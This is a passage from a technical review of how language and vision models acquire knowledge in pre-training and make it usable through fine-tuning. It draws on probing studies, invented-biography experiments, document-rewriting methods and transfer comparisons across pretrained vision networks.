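Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encrypted messages. An encrypted text whose key can in principle be worked out has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, yet it is easier to sort the messages by subject after decrypting them. They view representation learning in the same way. A network cannot add to the information that an image's pixels hold about its label, but it can compute features that a simple classifier can use to predict the label.

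In these terms, pre-training supplies the calculation and the method of adaptation determines the set 𝒱. The amount of knowledge a base model offers therefore depends on how it is adapted, just as a reader that could multiply would have found the full bit in the original pair. This fits the earlier result in which ELMo did better than BERT on an entailment task with frozen weights but worse after fine-tuning. 𝒱 is easy to write down for a linear probe but very hard to write down for fine-tuning, where it would contain every predictor that training can reach from a given starting point with a given amount of data.

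Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear readers, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A very flexible 𝒱 needs more data because the reader may memorise the sample. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information with linear readers to compare representations.

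Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether what a linear reader finds in a base model matters for later training. They took a relation that a language model had already learned, such as a place's continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for instance "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model to associate Paris and many other places with the labels for their continents, without mentioning continents. Then they checked whether the model also gave "crab" for Munich, which they had left out of fine-tuning.

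Before the fine-tuning, they trained a linear classifier to read the original answer from the model's internal representation of each place. Across 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy predicted how well the new labels carried over. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after they adjusted for how well the model could state the original facts, how many answers and training examples there were, and how often the names occur in pre-training text. Mehri and Schütze call facts "inert" if a model can recall them but cannot build on them in this way.

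They fine-tuned all the weights, so the final model could have used its knowledge in nonlinear ways, but apparently it mostly did not. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong label, the continent corresponding to that label was more often among the linear classifier's top answers than among the original model's. However, the evidence is a correlation across relations, and some relations might be both easier to read linearly and easier to learn from for a reason that the adjustments do not cover.

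### Storing and retrieving facts in a one-layer transformer

Usable information describes the gap between having a fact and using it, but does not explain how training produces the gap. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) investigates this by following a small network through both phases of training, partly to explain what Allen-Zhu and Li had observed with invented biographies. The network has the two main parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) turns the resulting mixture into a score for every possible next word.

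Each pre-training sentence consists of irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer, as in "… Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville". The relation phrase comes from a collection R of equivalent phrases, such as "comes from" and "hails from". Common facts appear with K different phrases and rare facts with one. Fine-tuning uses questions about n common facts, and each question contains only the subject and a marker p for the question format. The model is then tested on questions about the remaining facts.

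During pre-training, the attention part learns to ignore the irrelevant context and gives the subject and the phrase similar weight. The MLP learns to predict one of the phrases that followed Lincoln's name in the text when given the name alone, and "Hodgenville" when given the name and a phrase. Xu and Chen checked that the MLP is necessary. On a simplified version of the data, a transformer without one finished training with a loss of 5.59, when the lowest possible was 0.80.

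The model now gets its first question, "Lincoln" followed by p. The name calls up the birthplace, but it also calls up "was born in" and the other phrases, and these can score higher than the answer. Fine-tuning changes this as follows:

1. On each fine-tuning question the model wrongly gives some probability to the phrases linked with that subject.
2. Training lowers the scores of those phrases whenever p is present.
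3. Many subjects share the same phrases, so the corrections to a phrase add up. The correction to an individual answer comes from a single example and is small if n is much larger than the number of phrases.
4. When the model then gets a question about a person outside the fine-tuning set, p holds down the phrases linked with that person too. The stored birthplace is left with the highest score.

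The question format now acts as a trigger on the phrases, and learning this once is enough for all the facts stored with them. Because nearly all of the change concerns the single marker p, a low-rank update is enough to make it, which may explain why LoRA can work well for this purpose.

The same steps explain the failure. If no fact in the fine-tuning set used "hails from", then fine-tuning never trains p to suppress that phrase. For a person whose birthplace the model stored with that phrase, "hails from" still scores higher than the birthplace, so the model fails to answer the question even though the fact is in its weights. Xu and Chen call this a stylised form of hallucination. The resemblance is loose, because the model in the proof produces a relation phrase rather than a plausible but false town.

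Success therefore depends on how many phrases the fine-tuning facts cover together. Suppose there are 100 phrases and each common fact uses 5 of them at random. A given phrase is absent from one fine-tuning fact with probability 0.95, and from all n facts with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Fine-tuning facts | Phrases covered | Chance that all 5 phrases of a new fact are covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | about 10% |
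| 100 | 99% | about 97% |

The last column matters because, in the proof, one uncovered phrase is enough to block an answer. If each fact appeared with only one phrase, 100 fine-tuning facts would cover 63% of the phrases. Varied pre-training text therefore makes fine-tuning easier, an effect that theories of frozen features do not capture.

These percentages simplify the theorem. Its guarantee is that, once n exceeds a constant times the number of phrases, the share of wrong answers is at most

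|R| × exp( −nK² / (2|R|²) )

where |R| is the number of phrases. For 100 phrases, K = 5 and n = 100 the formula gives about 88, which is no guarantee at all, since a share cannot exceed 1. It only drops below 1 at around 3,700 fine-tuning facts, and reaches 1% at around 7,400. The theorem also has a negative half: if nK/|R| is below some constant, the error stays above a fixed level. The bound is probably very loose. In a test with 30 phrases, the model's accuracy on new questions rose from 38% with 10 fine-tuning examples to 91% with 20 and 100% with 40. Low-rank fine-tuning gave the same figures, although the proof requires far more data for it.

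Xu and Chen also trained GPT-2, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the artificial data. As the theorem predicts, its accuracy rose with the number of phrases per fact and the size of the fine-tuning set, and fell as the total number of phrases grew. When they pre-trained GPT-2 from scratch on films and their directors, with several phrasings for each fact, its accuracy on unseen films again improved with more phrasings and more fine-tuning data.

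Their test on an existing model is weaker evidence. They fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model on questions about capitals. It answered 26.4% of the test questions exactly when the fine-tuning set covered places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% when it covered obscure ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but page views are a rough stand-in for the number of phrasings in the pre-training text. Popular places might make better training examples simply because the model knows them better.

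### What these models leave out

In all three theories, knowledge comes first and the means of using it come later. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, reversed the order. They trained two copies of a small language model on invented capitals. One copy saw the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, written only as statements.

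Both copies could complete the statements for the new capitals almost perfectly. On "– Capital of X:", a list form that neither had seen in training, the statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the other 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts did not help. The second copy had learned how to retrieve facts before it learned the new ones. First-stage training with the wrong capitals still gave 63.9% on the list form, so the earlier facts did not need to be true for that training to help. Accuracy on some other unseen forms improved much less, rising only from 3.9% to 16.5% on "X's capital is".

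The result agrees with Xu and Chen that a format learned on some facts carries over to others. But their proof depends on phrases already attached to stored facts, so it cannot explain a format learned in advance. Jang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's internal state just before the answer. Shifting that state in a fixed direction in the statement-only copy, without changing the weights, raised its accuracy on the list form from 0 to 92.1%.

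Xu and Chen's model also has only one relation, so a question never has to indicate whether it is about the place of birth or of death. The model assumes that the codes for different words do not overlap, and a single marker stands for the whole question. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the relation vary. Their one-layer transformer sees a few subject–answer pairs in the prompt, has to infer which relation connects them, and then recalls the answer for a new subject. They prove that the number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. If that power were 2, going from a million facts to a billion would raise the requirement by a factor of about 2.25. Mobilisation therefore takes few examples relative to the number of facts, but Huang and Lee build the store of facts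 into the network by hand, so their result leaves open whether pre-training would produce a store that is as easy to use.

Fine-tuning can also disturb pre-trained representations, a possibility that the bounds for frozen features exclude by design. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that networks pre-trained on several tasks at once develop a shared representation, much as the theory assumes. But fine-tuning on some of those tasks, which lead to unusually different representations when trained alone, failed to update the shared part, so what the network learned on one task did not transfer to the others. Adding data from these tasks to the fine-tuning mix made generalisation worse, whereas under the bounds more task data can only help.

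Longer pre-training does no harm in any of these models either. In the bounds for shared representations, the pre-training term only shrinks as the data grow, and Xu and Chen's network stores its facts more firmly the longer it trains. Researchers who observed that longer pre-training can make a language model harder to fine-tune needed a different linear model to explain it, which follows the weights during fine-tuning.

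## Controlled experiments with invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li trained full transformer language models from scratch on simplified text consisting of biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then checked whether fine-tuning could teach the models to answer questions about these people.

### The biographies and the test

Each invented person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program draws the first five independently at random, from lists that include 200 cities, 300 universities and 263 employers. The employer determines the sixth. The program then writes one sentence per attribute, picking each from about 50 templates. In one example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of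 Technology (MIT) and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the six sentences always come in the same order, and the name appears only at the start.

The experiment then has three steps:

1. A network in the style of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trains from random weights on all 100,000 biographies. It sees each one about 540 times.
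2. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer six questions about each person in one half of the population, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. The model answers the same six questions about the other half. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated all the text their models were trained on, and it contains no questions about anyone in the test half. Ordinary web text, even with the test questions removed, could still contain a similar question, a French translation or an ungrammatical version. The program also assigned each person's birthplace and employer at random, so a model could not work them out from general knowledge. If it answers correctly more often than chance, it must be using the person's biography.

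### Recitation without answers

After pre-training, the model predicted the first word of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered nearly all the questions about that half but almost none about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for a setting that would work by trying full fine-tuning with several learning rates and LoRA updates of many ranks. They also trained a network of 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 per person, and showed it each biography 1,350 times. None of this helped much. The best LoRA runs on the basic data averaged 9.7% across the six attributes. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen.

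Birth dates were the exception, at 33%, while the other five attributes averaged about 5%. Every biography in the basic data gives the birth date right after the name. When the model learns to predict "October 2, 1996", the name is almost the only information it has, and a question also provides the name. By the time it has to predict the employer, it has also read a date, a city, a university and a major, and it can use any of them as a cue.

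### Varying the text

If the model relies on the wrong cues, changing the text around each fact should make those cues less useful. Allen-Zhu and Li call this change knowledge augmentation. They kept the facts, the network and the number of training steps the same and varied only the biographies. The table gives the accuracy on people outside the fine-tuning set.

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
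|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different words, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and random orders | 96.6% |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with five biographies per person saw each biography about a fifth as often. The gain therefore comes from variety rather than more training. Translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%, and repeating the full name in every sentence also helped. The pattern was similar with biographies written by Meta's Llama, which read more like real ones.

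Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. In five reworded biographies with a fixed order, Anya's employer still always comes after the same date, city, university and major. Shuffling the sentences separately in each biography breaks that link, but giving each person a single random order does not, because that person's sentences still always appear in the same order. A single random order also removes the advantage that birth dates had from always coming first.

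### Where the model's knowledge of the employer appears

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with a method they call position probing. They freeze the pretrained model, feed it a biography and stop just before each of the six attributes. At each stop they train a linear classifier on the activations in the network's last layer to predict all six attributes, including those the text has not reached yet. They also allow a very small update to the layer that encodes the input words, because the task is new.

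In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier correctly predicted the first word of the employer 1.2% of the time at the position just before the birth city, 1.3% before the university and 2.4% before the major. Always guessing the most common answer would give 1.5%. Just before the employer itself, accuracy jumped to 99.5%. The model had apparently memorised something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT works at Meta", so a question that gives only the name lacks the cue the model needs.

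With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified the employer with 99.9% accuracy at the first position tested, when the model had read little more than the name. The employer comes first in about one in six shuffled biographies, so accuracy of around 17% at that position would mean little, but 99.9% shows that the model can now get the employer from the name itself.

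In another version of the data, the order of the pairs varied, but the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before its city. The classifier predicted the birth city much better once the model had read the birth date, and the other pairs showed the same pattern. So even with moderate variety, a model can attach one attribute to another instead of to the person.

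A simpler probe gives the model only a person's name and trains a classifier on the resulting representation. Across many versions of the biographies, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions. Varied text makes it possible for a linear classifier to extract the employer from the representation of the name. The match between the two accuracies is a correlation, but the researchers chose the versions themselves, so the text is clearly what raises both.

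Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the problem comes from reading in one direction. They changed the network to attend to words on both sides, as BERT does, and trained it to fill in blanked-out words. After fine-tuning, it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, however varied the training text was. They explain that in "Bellevue, WA" each word is a good clue to the other, so the network has little reason to connect either with the person. In contrast, a birth month and a birth year give no clue to each other, and many majors are single words.

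### How celebrities help everyone else

Developers can't rewrite every document on the web, so it matters whether varied text about some people helps a model answer questions about others. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each. The original people, the "minority", still had only one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities, then tested it only on questions about the minority.

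Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their own biographies had not changed. When Llama wrote the biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the model now connected the minority's attributes more directly with their names. When general text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrities' biographies, the model still could not answer the questions. The benefit shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the minority's sentences came in a fixed order.

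Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They trained a 44-million-weight transformer on similar biographies, but generated a new biography each time a person came up, and tested the network with sentence templates it had not seen for that person. The network learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value is overall. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

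During the flat period, the network learned to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network from scratch with attention patterns copied from an earlier one. When the patterns came from after the earlier network's flat period, the new network had no flat period.

The flat period was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Seeing some people often seems to let the network build its lookup mechanism early, and the mechanism then works for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues add that the effect may be larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, where the minority's biographies repeat word for word. Their results also complicate the common account, because these networks develop part of the mechanism for retrieving facts during pre-training, before they have stored most of the facts.

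### Putting questions into pre-training

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the two phases, training a model from scratch on all the biographies together with the questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person, and 77.7% with biographies written by Llama. Varying the biographies made little difference here.

The training curves show that the model first learned to answer the training questions, then learned the biographies of the people in those questions, and much later learned the biographies of the others. It began to answer questions about the others only after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who learns the subject from past exam papers. The order fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that a model can learn how to retrieve facts first and apply the skill to facts it learns later.

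*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models of 20, 124 and 210 million weights in this mixed way. They scored about 80%, on a more lenient measure of overlap with the right answer, when asked about people whose questions were not in the training data. The recipe is hard to copy directly at scale. Questions made up 80% of Allen-Zhu and Li's training text, and a higher share worked better. In the corpus for the first Llama models, only 2% of the tokens came from StackExchange, a large question-and-answer site.

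### What the results mean for the two phases

The experiment is some of the best evidence that acquisition and mobilisation fail in different ways. The trained model failed the questions, as would a model that had never seen the biographies, but only the trained model could complete the sentence about Anya's employer when given the preceding text.

The result also counts against treating adaptation as a separate problem. The pre-training text caused the failure, and none of the fine-tuning methods that Allen-Zhu and Li tried repaired it. The pre-training score would not have revealed the problem, since the model trained on one biography per person and the model trained on five varied ones both predicted their training text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, the first reached 9.7% accuracy and the second 96.6%.

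This counts against the practice of improving the upstream score and leaving the rest to adaptation. It does not quite refute independence, because varied biographies may be best for every method of adaptation.

There is also a dispute about whether the model failed to acquire the fact or failed to mobilise it. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, the model has encoded Anya's employer, because it can reproduce it in the original context. But the probes found no direct link from Anya's name to Meta, so one could say that the model learned a text that mentions the fact without learning the fact itself, which would make this a failure of acquisition.

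One counterargument is that the model should be able to reach Anya's employer indirectly, by starting from her name and reciting her biography until it gets to the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning examples paired each question with only the answer, so they did not teach the model to recite first. Their negative result covers many settings of one kind of fine-tuning, but it does not show that no later training could help.

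### How far the setting generalises

The models are tiny by current standards, but size is unlikely to explain the results, because Allen-Zhu and Li report similar ones in follow-up work with networks of up to 1 billion weights and data on up to 20 million people. The training data is a more serious difference from current models. Before fine-tuning, the models were trained only on biographies, which contained no questions, and on the same text hundreds of times.

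The program draws most attributes independently, so the model can't use the connections found among real facts, such as that between a person's name and country of birth. This makes the measurement clean, but models trained on real text have more ways to arrive at a correct answer. Real people also appear in text at very unequal rates, and Zucchet and colleagues found that this changes how quickly a network learns.

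The failures here do not seem to come from exact-match scoring, which could in principle hide partial knowledge, such as a correct month with a wrong year. The probes had to predict only the first word of the employer, and in the model trained on one biography per person they did no better than guessing until just before the answer. The test questions used the same wording as the fine-tuning questions, so the 96.6% success rate shows that the skill carries over to new people but does not test whether it carries over to new phrasings.

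### Repeating the test on pretrained models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, ran a similar test on Llama-2, which was already pretrained on a large amount of web text. They continued pretraining it on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which were mostly too recent to be in its original training data, until it gave almost all the probability to the correct next word throughout the articles. They then fine-tuned it on questions about other films. The table shows the share of questions about the new articles that each of two sizes of the model answered exactly.

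| Training | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None on the new articles | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| New articles, then questions about other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Questions and articles about other films, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Llama-2 again memorised the articles almost perfectly but could not answer most questions about them, though it performed well above Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which scored near zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already learned something about retrieving facts from its varied pre-training data, which included questions and answers. Fine-tuning on questions after the new articles added only 3 to 5 points, while training on the questions first added far more. Reduced forgetting did not explain this benefit, because mixing the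 new articles into the later fine-tuning to prevent forgetting did not improve accuracy.

The method also worked on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 answered 29.6% of the questions after training directly on the biographies, and 58.1% when it had first trained on questions and articles about other Wikipedia topics. A model can therefore learn in advance how to take in documents in a way that lets it use their contents, and the order of the training stages matters.

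Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, stayed closer to the original design. They invented 1,000 people with five attributes each and continued pre-training two existing models on either one biography or three reworded ones per person. They fine-tuned on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half, with five wordings of each question.

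| Model | Fine-tuned on questions? | One biography | Three biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion weights | no | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion weights | yes | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | no | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | yes | 89.6% | 94.2% |

The near-zero result does not carry over to these models. With one biography per person, fine-tuning raised Qwen 2's score from 7.1% to 52.8%, which looks like mobilisation as the common account describes it. Rewording helped Qwen 2 before fine-tuning but added less than 2 points after it. The models had been pretrained on a lot of varied text about real people, so the celebrity effect may explain why the results differ. But Zhu and colleagues also used a hundredth as many people as Allen-Zhu and Li, and we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from that.

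Even trivial changes to the formatting of the biographies can help. When Zhu and colleagues put them in quotation marks, indented them or inserted extra spaces, Qwen 2's score before fine-tuning rose from 7.1% to 24.3%, about as much as with three reworded versions. Adding a training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights raised the score to 43.2%. Randomly inserting, deleting and swapping words reduced the score to zero, probably because such edits can damage the facts.

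### Rewriting documents so that models can use them

Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers to rewrite rare but important documents before pre-training, and said a small model is good enough to do this. Researchers now often rewrite new documents before adding them to an existing model. A typical prompt, which *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) prints in full, tells a language model to express the same ideas differently while keeping names, places and terminology intact. *PASTA* (2026) adds generated questions and answers to the paraphrases.

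In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite each of 200 short Wikipedia passages up to 3,200 times. They then trained the same model on the rewrites and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. Their proposed method uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for such things as key concepts, case studies and a discussion between two readers.

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
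|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Text from the seven prompts | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

The trained model therefore did as well from memory as the original model did with the passage in its prompt. This took 120 million tokens of synthetic text, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. A competing method reached about 71% with 27 rewritten versions of each passage and 58% with 5.

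With so many generated questions, some probably resemble the test questions, which is the problem Allen-Zhu and Li designed their data to exclude. This overlap cannot explain most of the gain, because paraphrases alone reached 86.9%. Results on longer texts were much weaker. On multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, a different model's accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 57.0%, even with 455 million tokens of synthetic text.

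Tang and colleagues also found that the kind of variety matters. One competing method uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model, rewarding it when the resulting text improves answers. This method did best with small amounts of text but levelled off at 74.2% because its output became repetitive. Likewise, more passes over the same sentences did not help in the experiments with invented biographies.

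Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model devise its own ways of studying each document. A model with 8 billion weights trained this way scored 66% on a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, about four times the score from plain fine-tuning on the same documents. They also used the method at pre-training scale.

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, got some of the benefit without any rewriting. They replaced randomly chosen words in the model's input with other words, but still trained it to predict the original next word. When the model predicts an employer, for example, some of the preceding words may be wrong, and the wrong words differ on each pass. The model therefore can't depend on an exact sequence of preceding words, as position probing showed that Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

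Across four collections of documents, the average accuracy of the open model Mistral-7B was 13.8% before training on them, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with corrupted inputs. On one collection, training on the original text with corrupted inputs gave a higher score than ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked best. Unlike the random edits that Zhu and colleagues tried, this method never changes the words the model has to predict, which may be why it helps rather than harms.

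Besides requiring computation, all of these methods can harm a model's other abilities. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) notes that large models can easily memorise a small set of documents, but often become much worse at unrelated tasks in the process. The usual defence is to mix general text back into the later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that models whose original pre-training included specialised documents kept their advantage over models whose pre-training left them out, however much general text the later training included.

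## Comparisons across pretrained vision models

In the experiments with invented biographies, two models with almost identical pre-training scores reached 9.7% and 96.6% after fine-tuning. Finding out whether pre-training scores are such poor predictors among ordinary models requires comparing many of them. Vision researchers have done this most systematically, mostly between 2018 and 2023. Their networks no longer set records, but the relations between scores before and after transfer are still relevant to knowledge acquisition and mobilisation.

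### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to later tasks

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested the common assumption in vision research at the time that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet photographs also do better on other image tasks. They adapted each of 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 datasets, including photographs of food, cars, flowers and textures. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe and separately fine-tuned the whole network.

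Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before averaging over datasets, because a gain of one percentage point matters more at 98% accuracy than at 50%. Moving from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. On this scale, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average probe accuracy on the other datasets and 0.96 with average fine-tuned accuracy.

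They got these figures only after retraining every network with the same settings. When they used the checkpoints that the networks' developers had published, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four choices in how developers had trained some of the networks on ImageNet:

- label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label;
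- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- an extra classifier attached partway through the network;
- normalisation layers without their usual scaling parameter.

These four training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and some slightly improved it. But probe accuracy differed about as much between networks trained with all four and networks trained with none as it did between the best and worst of the 16 architectures. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the settings. Because the architecture stayed the same while the settings changed, this part of the study shows that the settings caused the differences, which the correlations alone do not.

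A training recipe that suits the upstream task can damage the features. In *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) suggest that this happens because the usual classification loss pulls all images in a category towards one point. For example, ImageNet's "football helmet" category contains both helmets on their own and players wearing them in a match. A network that gives both the same features loses a difference that a later task might need. Feng and colleagues instead had the network classify each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so that a category could form several clusters. The table shows average percentage accuracy over nine downstream datasets.

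| Pre-training on ImageNet | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual classification loss | 68.5 | 87.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour loss | 77.6 | 88.0 |
| BYOL, which uses no labels | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The nearest-neighbour loss beats the usual loss by 9 points with a linear classifier and by 0.3 points after fine-tuning. BYOL beats the usual loss by 6 points with a linear classifier but trails it by 1 point after fine-tuning. The comparison with BYOL is loose because that network came from a public release and had trained for 1,000 passes over ImageNet, while the other two had trained for 90.

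### Diminishing returns from the upstream score

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, studied what happens as the upstream score keeps rising. They gathered more than 4,800 experiments that other researchers had run for other purposes, with networks of ten million to ten billion weights. Most were vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. Pre-training used either JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labelled images, or a 14-million-image version of ImageNet. They measured performance on 25 downstream tasks, mainly with linear probes trained on a few labelled examples per category.

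They wanted the best downstream score available at each upstream score, not the average, which depends on which networks researchers happened to train. A developer can combine any two networks by choosing one at random to answer each question. If one network scores 40% upstream and 60% downstream, and another scores 50% and 80%, an even mixture scores 45% and 70%. The upper edge of all such mixtures gives the best available trade. Abnar and colleagues fitted this curve to it:

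e_DS = k · (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_DS and e_US are the downstream and upstream errors, k and α set the shape of the curve, and e_IR is the downstream error that would remain if the upstream error fell to zero. If k is 0.5, α is 1 and e_IR is 0.2, halving the upstream error from 40% to 20% lowers the downstream error from 40% to 30%. Even a perfect upstream score would leave the downstream error at 20%.

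For many tasks the fitted e_IR was well above zero, and performance on several tasks stopped improving within the range of networks studied. The remaining error cannot all come from ambiguous images in the downstream task, because it shrank when the classifier had more labelled examples and varied with the pre-training dataset. The exact ceilings are less certain because they come from extending a fitted curve to a perfect upstream score.

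Kornblith and colleagues found a linear relationship between upstream and downstream accuracy on the log-odds scale. Abnar and colleagues found a curve even on that scale, and suspect that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show it. They also found that, among networks with similar upstream accuracy, the one that did best on one task could be much worse than the best network on another.

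In a further experiment, Abnar and colleagues varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, on the network's final classification layer, or head. Increasing it beyond a certain strength lowered upstream accuracy but continued to raise accuracy on some downstream tasks. Their explanation is that a restricted head can hold less information, so training pushes that information into the layers below, which developers keep for downstream tasks. The best strength varied between downstream tasks, so no single checkpoint was best for all of them.

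### Masked autoencoders and contrastive networks

Linear probing and fine-tuning results differ most for networks pretrained without labels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches at random and train a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a small decoder, discarded after pretraining, fills in the rest. Contrastive methods such as MoCo v3 crop or recolour a photograph in two different ways, then train the network to give the two copies similar features and other photographs different ones.

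The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The fine-tuning scores come from He and colleagues, and the probe scores come from *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023).

| Network | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, base size | 76.1 | 83.2 |
| Masked autoencoder, base size | 66.0 | 83.6 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 74.4 | 85.9 |
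| Masked autoencoder, huge | 76.0 | 86.9 |

At the base size, the masked autoencoder trails MoCo v3 by 10 points with a linear probe but leads by 0.4 points after fine-tuning. That lead would not mean much by itself, but it grows to 1.8 points at the large size. The masked autoencoder also scores higher on a standard object detection test, 53.3 against 49.3. A developer who chose by linear probe would have picked the weaker network for these uses.

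A contrastive loss compares images by taking the dot product of their features, which is close to what a linear classifier does. A masked autoencoder's encoder only has to supply what the decoder needs to reconstruct pixels, and the decoder can combine features nonlinearly. In the terms of Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, the encoder's features contain more information usable by a flexible predictor than by a linear one.

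Varying the decoder's depth gives the same pattern. With a decoder of one block (the repeated unit of a transformer), the large masked autoencoder scored 65.5% with a linear probe and 84.8% after fine-tuning. With eight blocks it scored 73.5% and 84.9%. He and colleagues think that a shallow decoder leaves some of the pixel reconstruction to the encoder's last layers, which fine-tuning can adapt but a linear probe cannot.

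Full fine-tuning on ImageNet is a doubtful measure of what pre-training stored, however. The base-size network reaches 82.3% when it trains on the labels from random weights, only 1.3 points below the masked autoencoder. Much of the fine-tuned score could therefore be new learning. He and colleagues narrowed this down by unfreezing only part of the large network, which has 24 blocks:

- With every block frozen, a linear probe scored 73.5%.
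- Retraining half of the last block raised this to 79.1%.
- Retraining the whole of the last block raised it to 81.0%.
- Retraining four to six blocks came close to full fine-tuning.

Retraining only one of the masked autoencoder's 24 blocks raised accuracy by 7.5 points. The frozen blocks must have supplied the information for that gain in a form that a linear classifier could not use, so the gain is better evidence of stored but inaccessible features than the score after full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 scored lower than the masked autoencoder in every partial fine-tuning test, and was 2.6 points behind with four blocks retrained.

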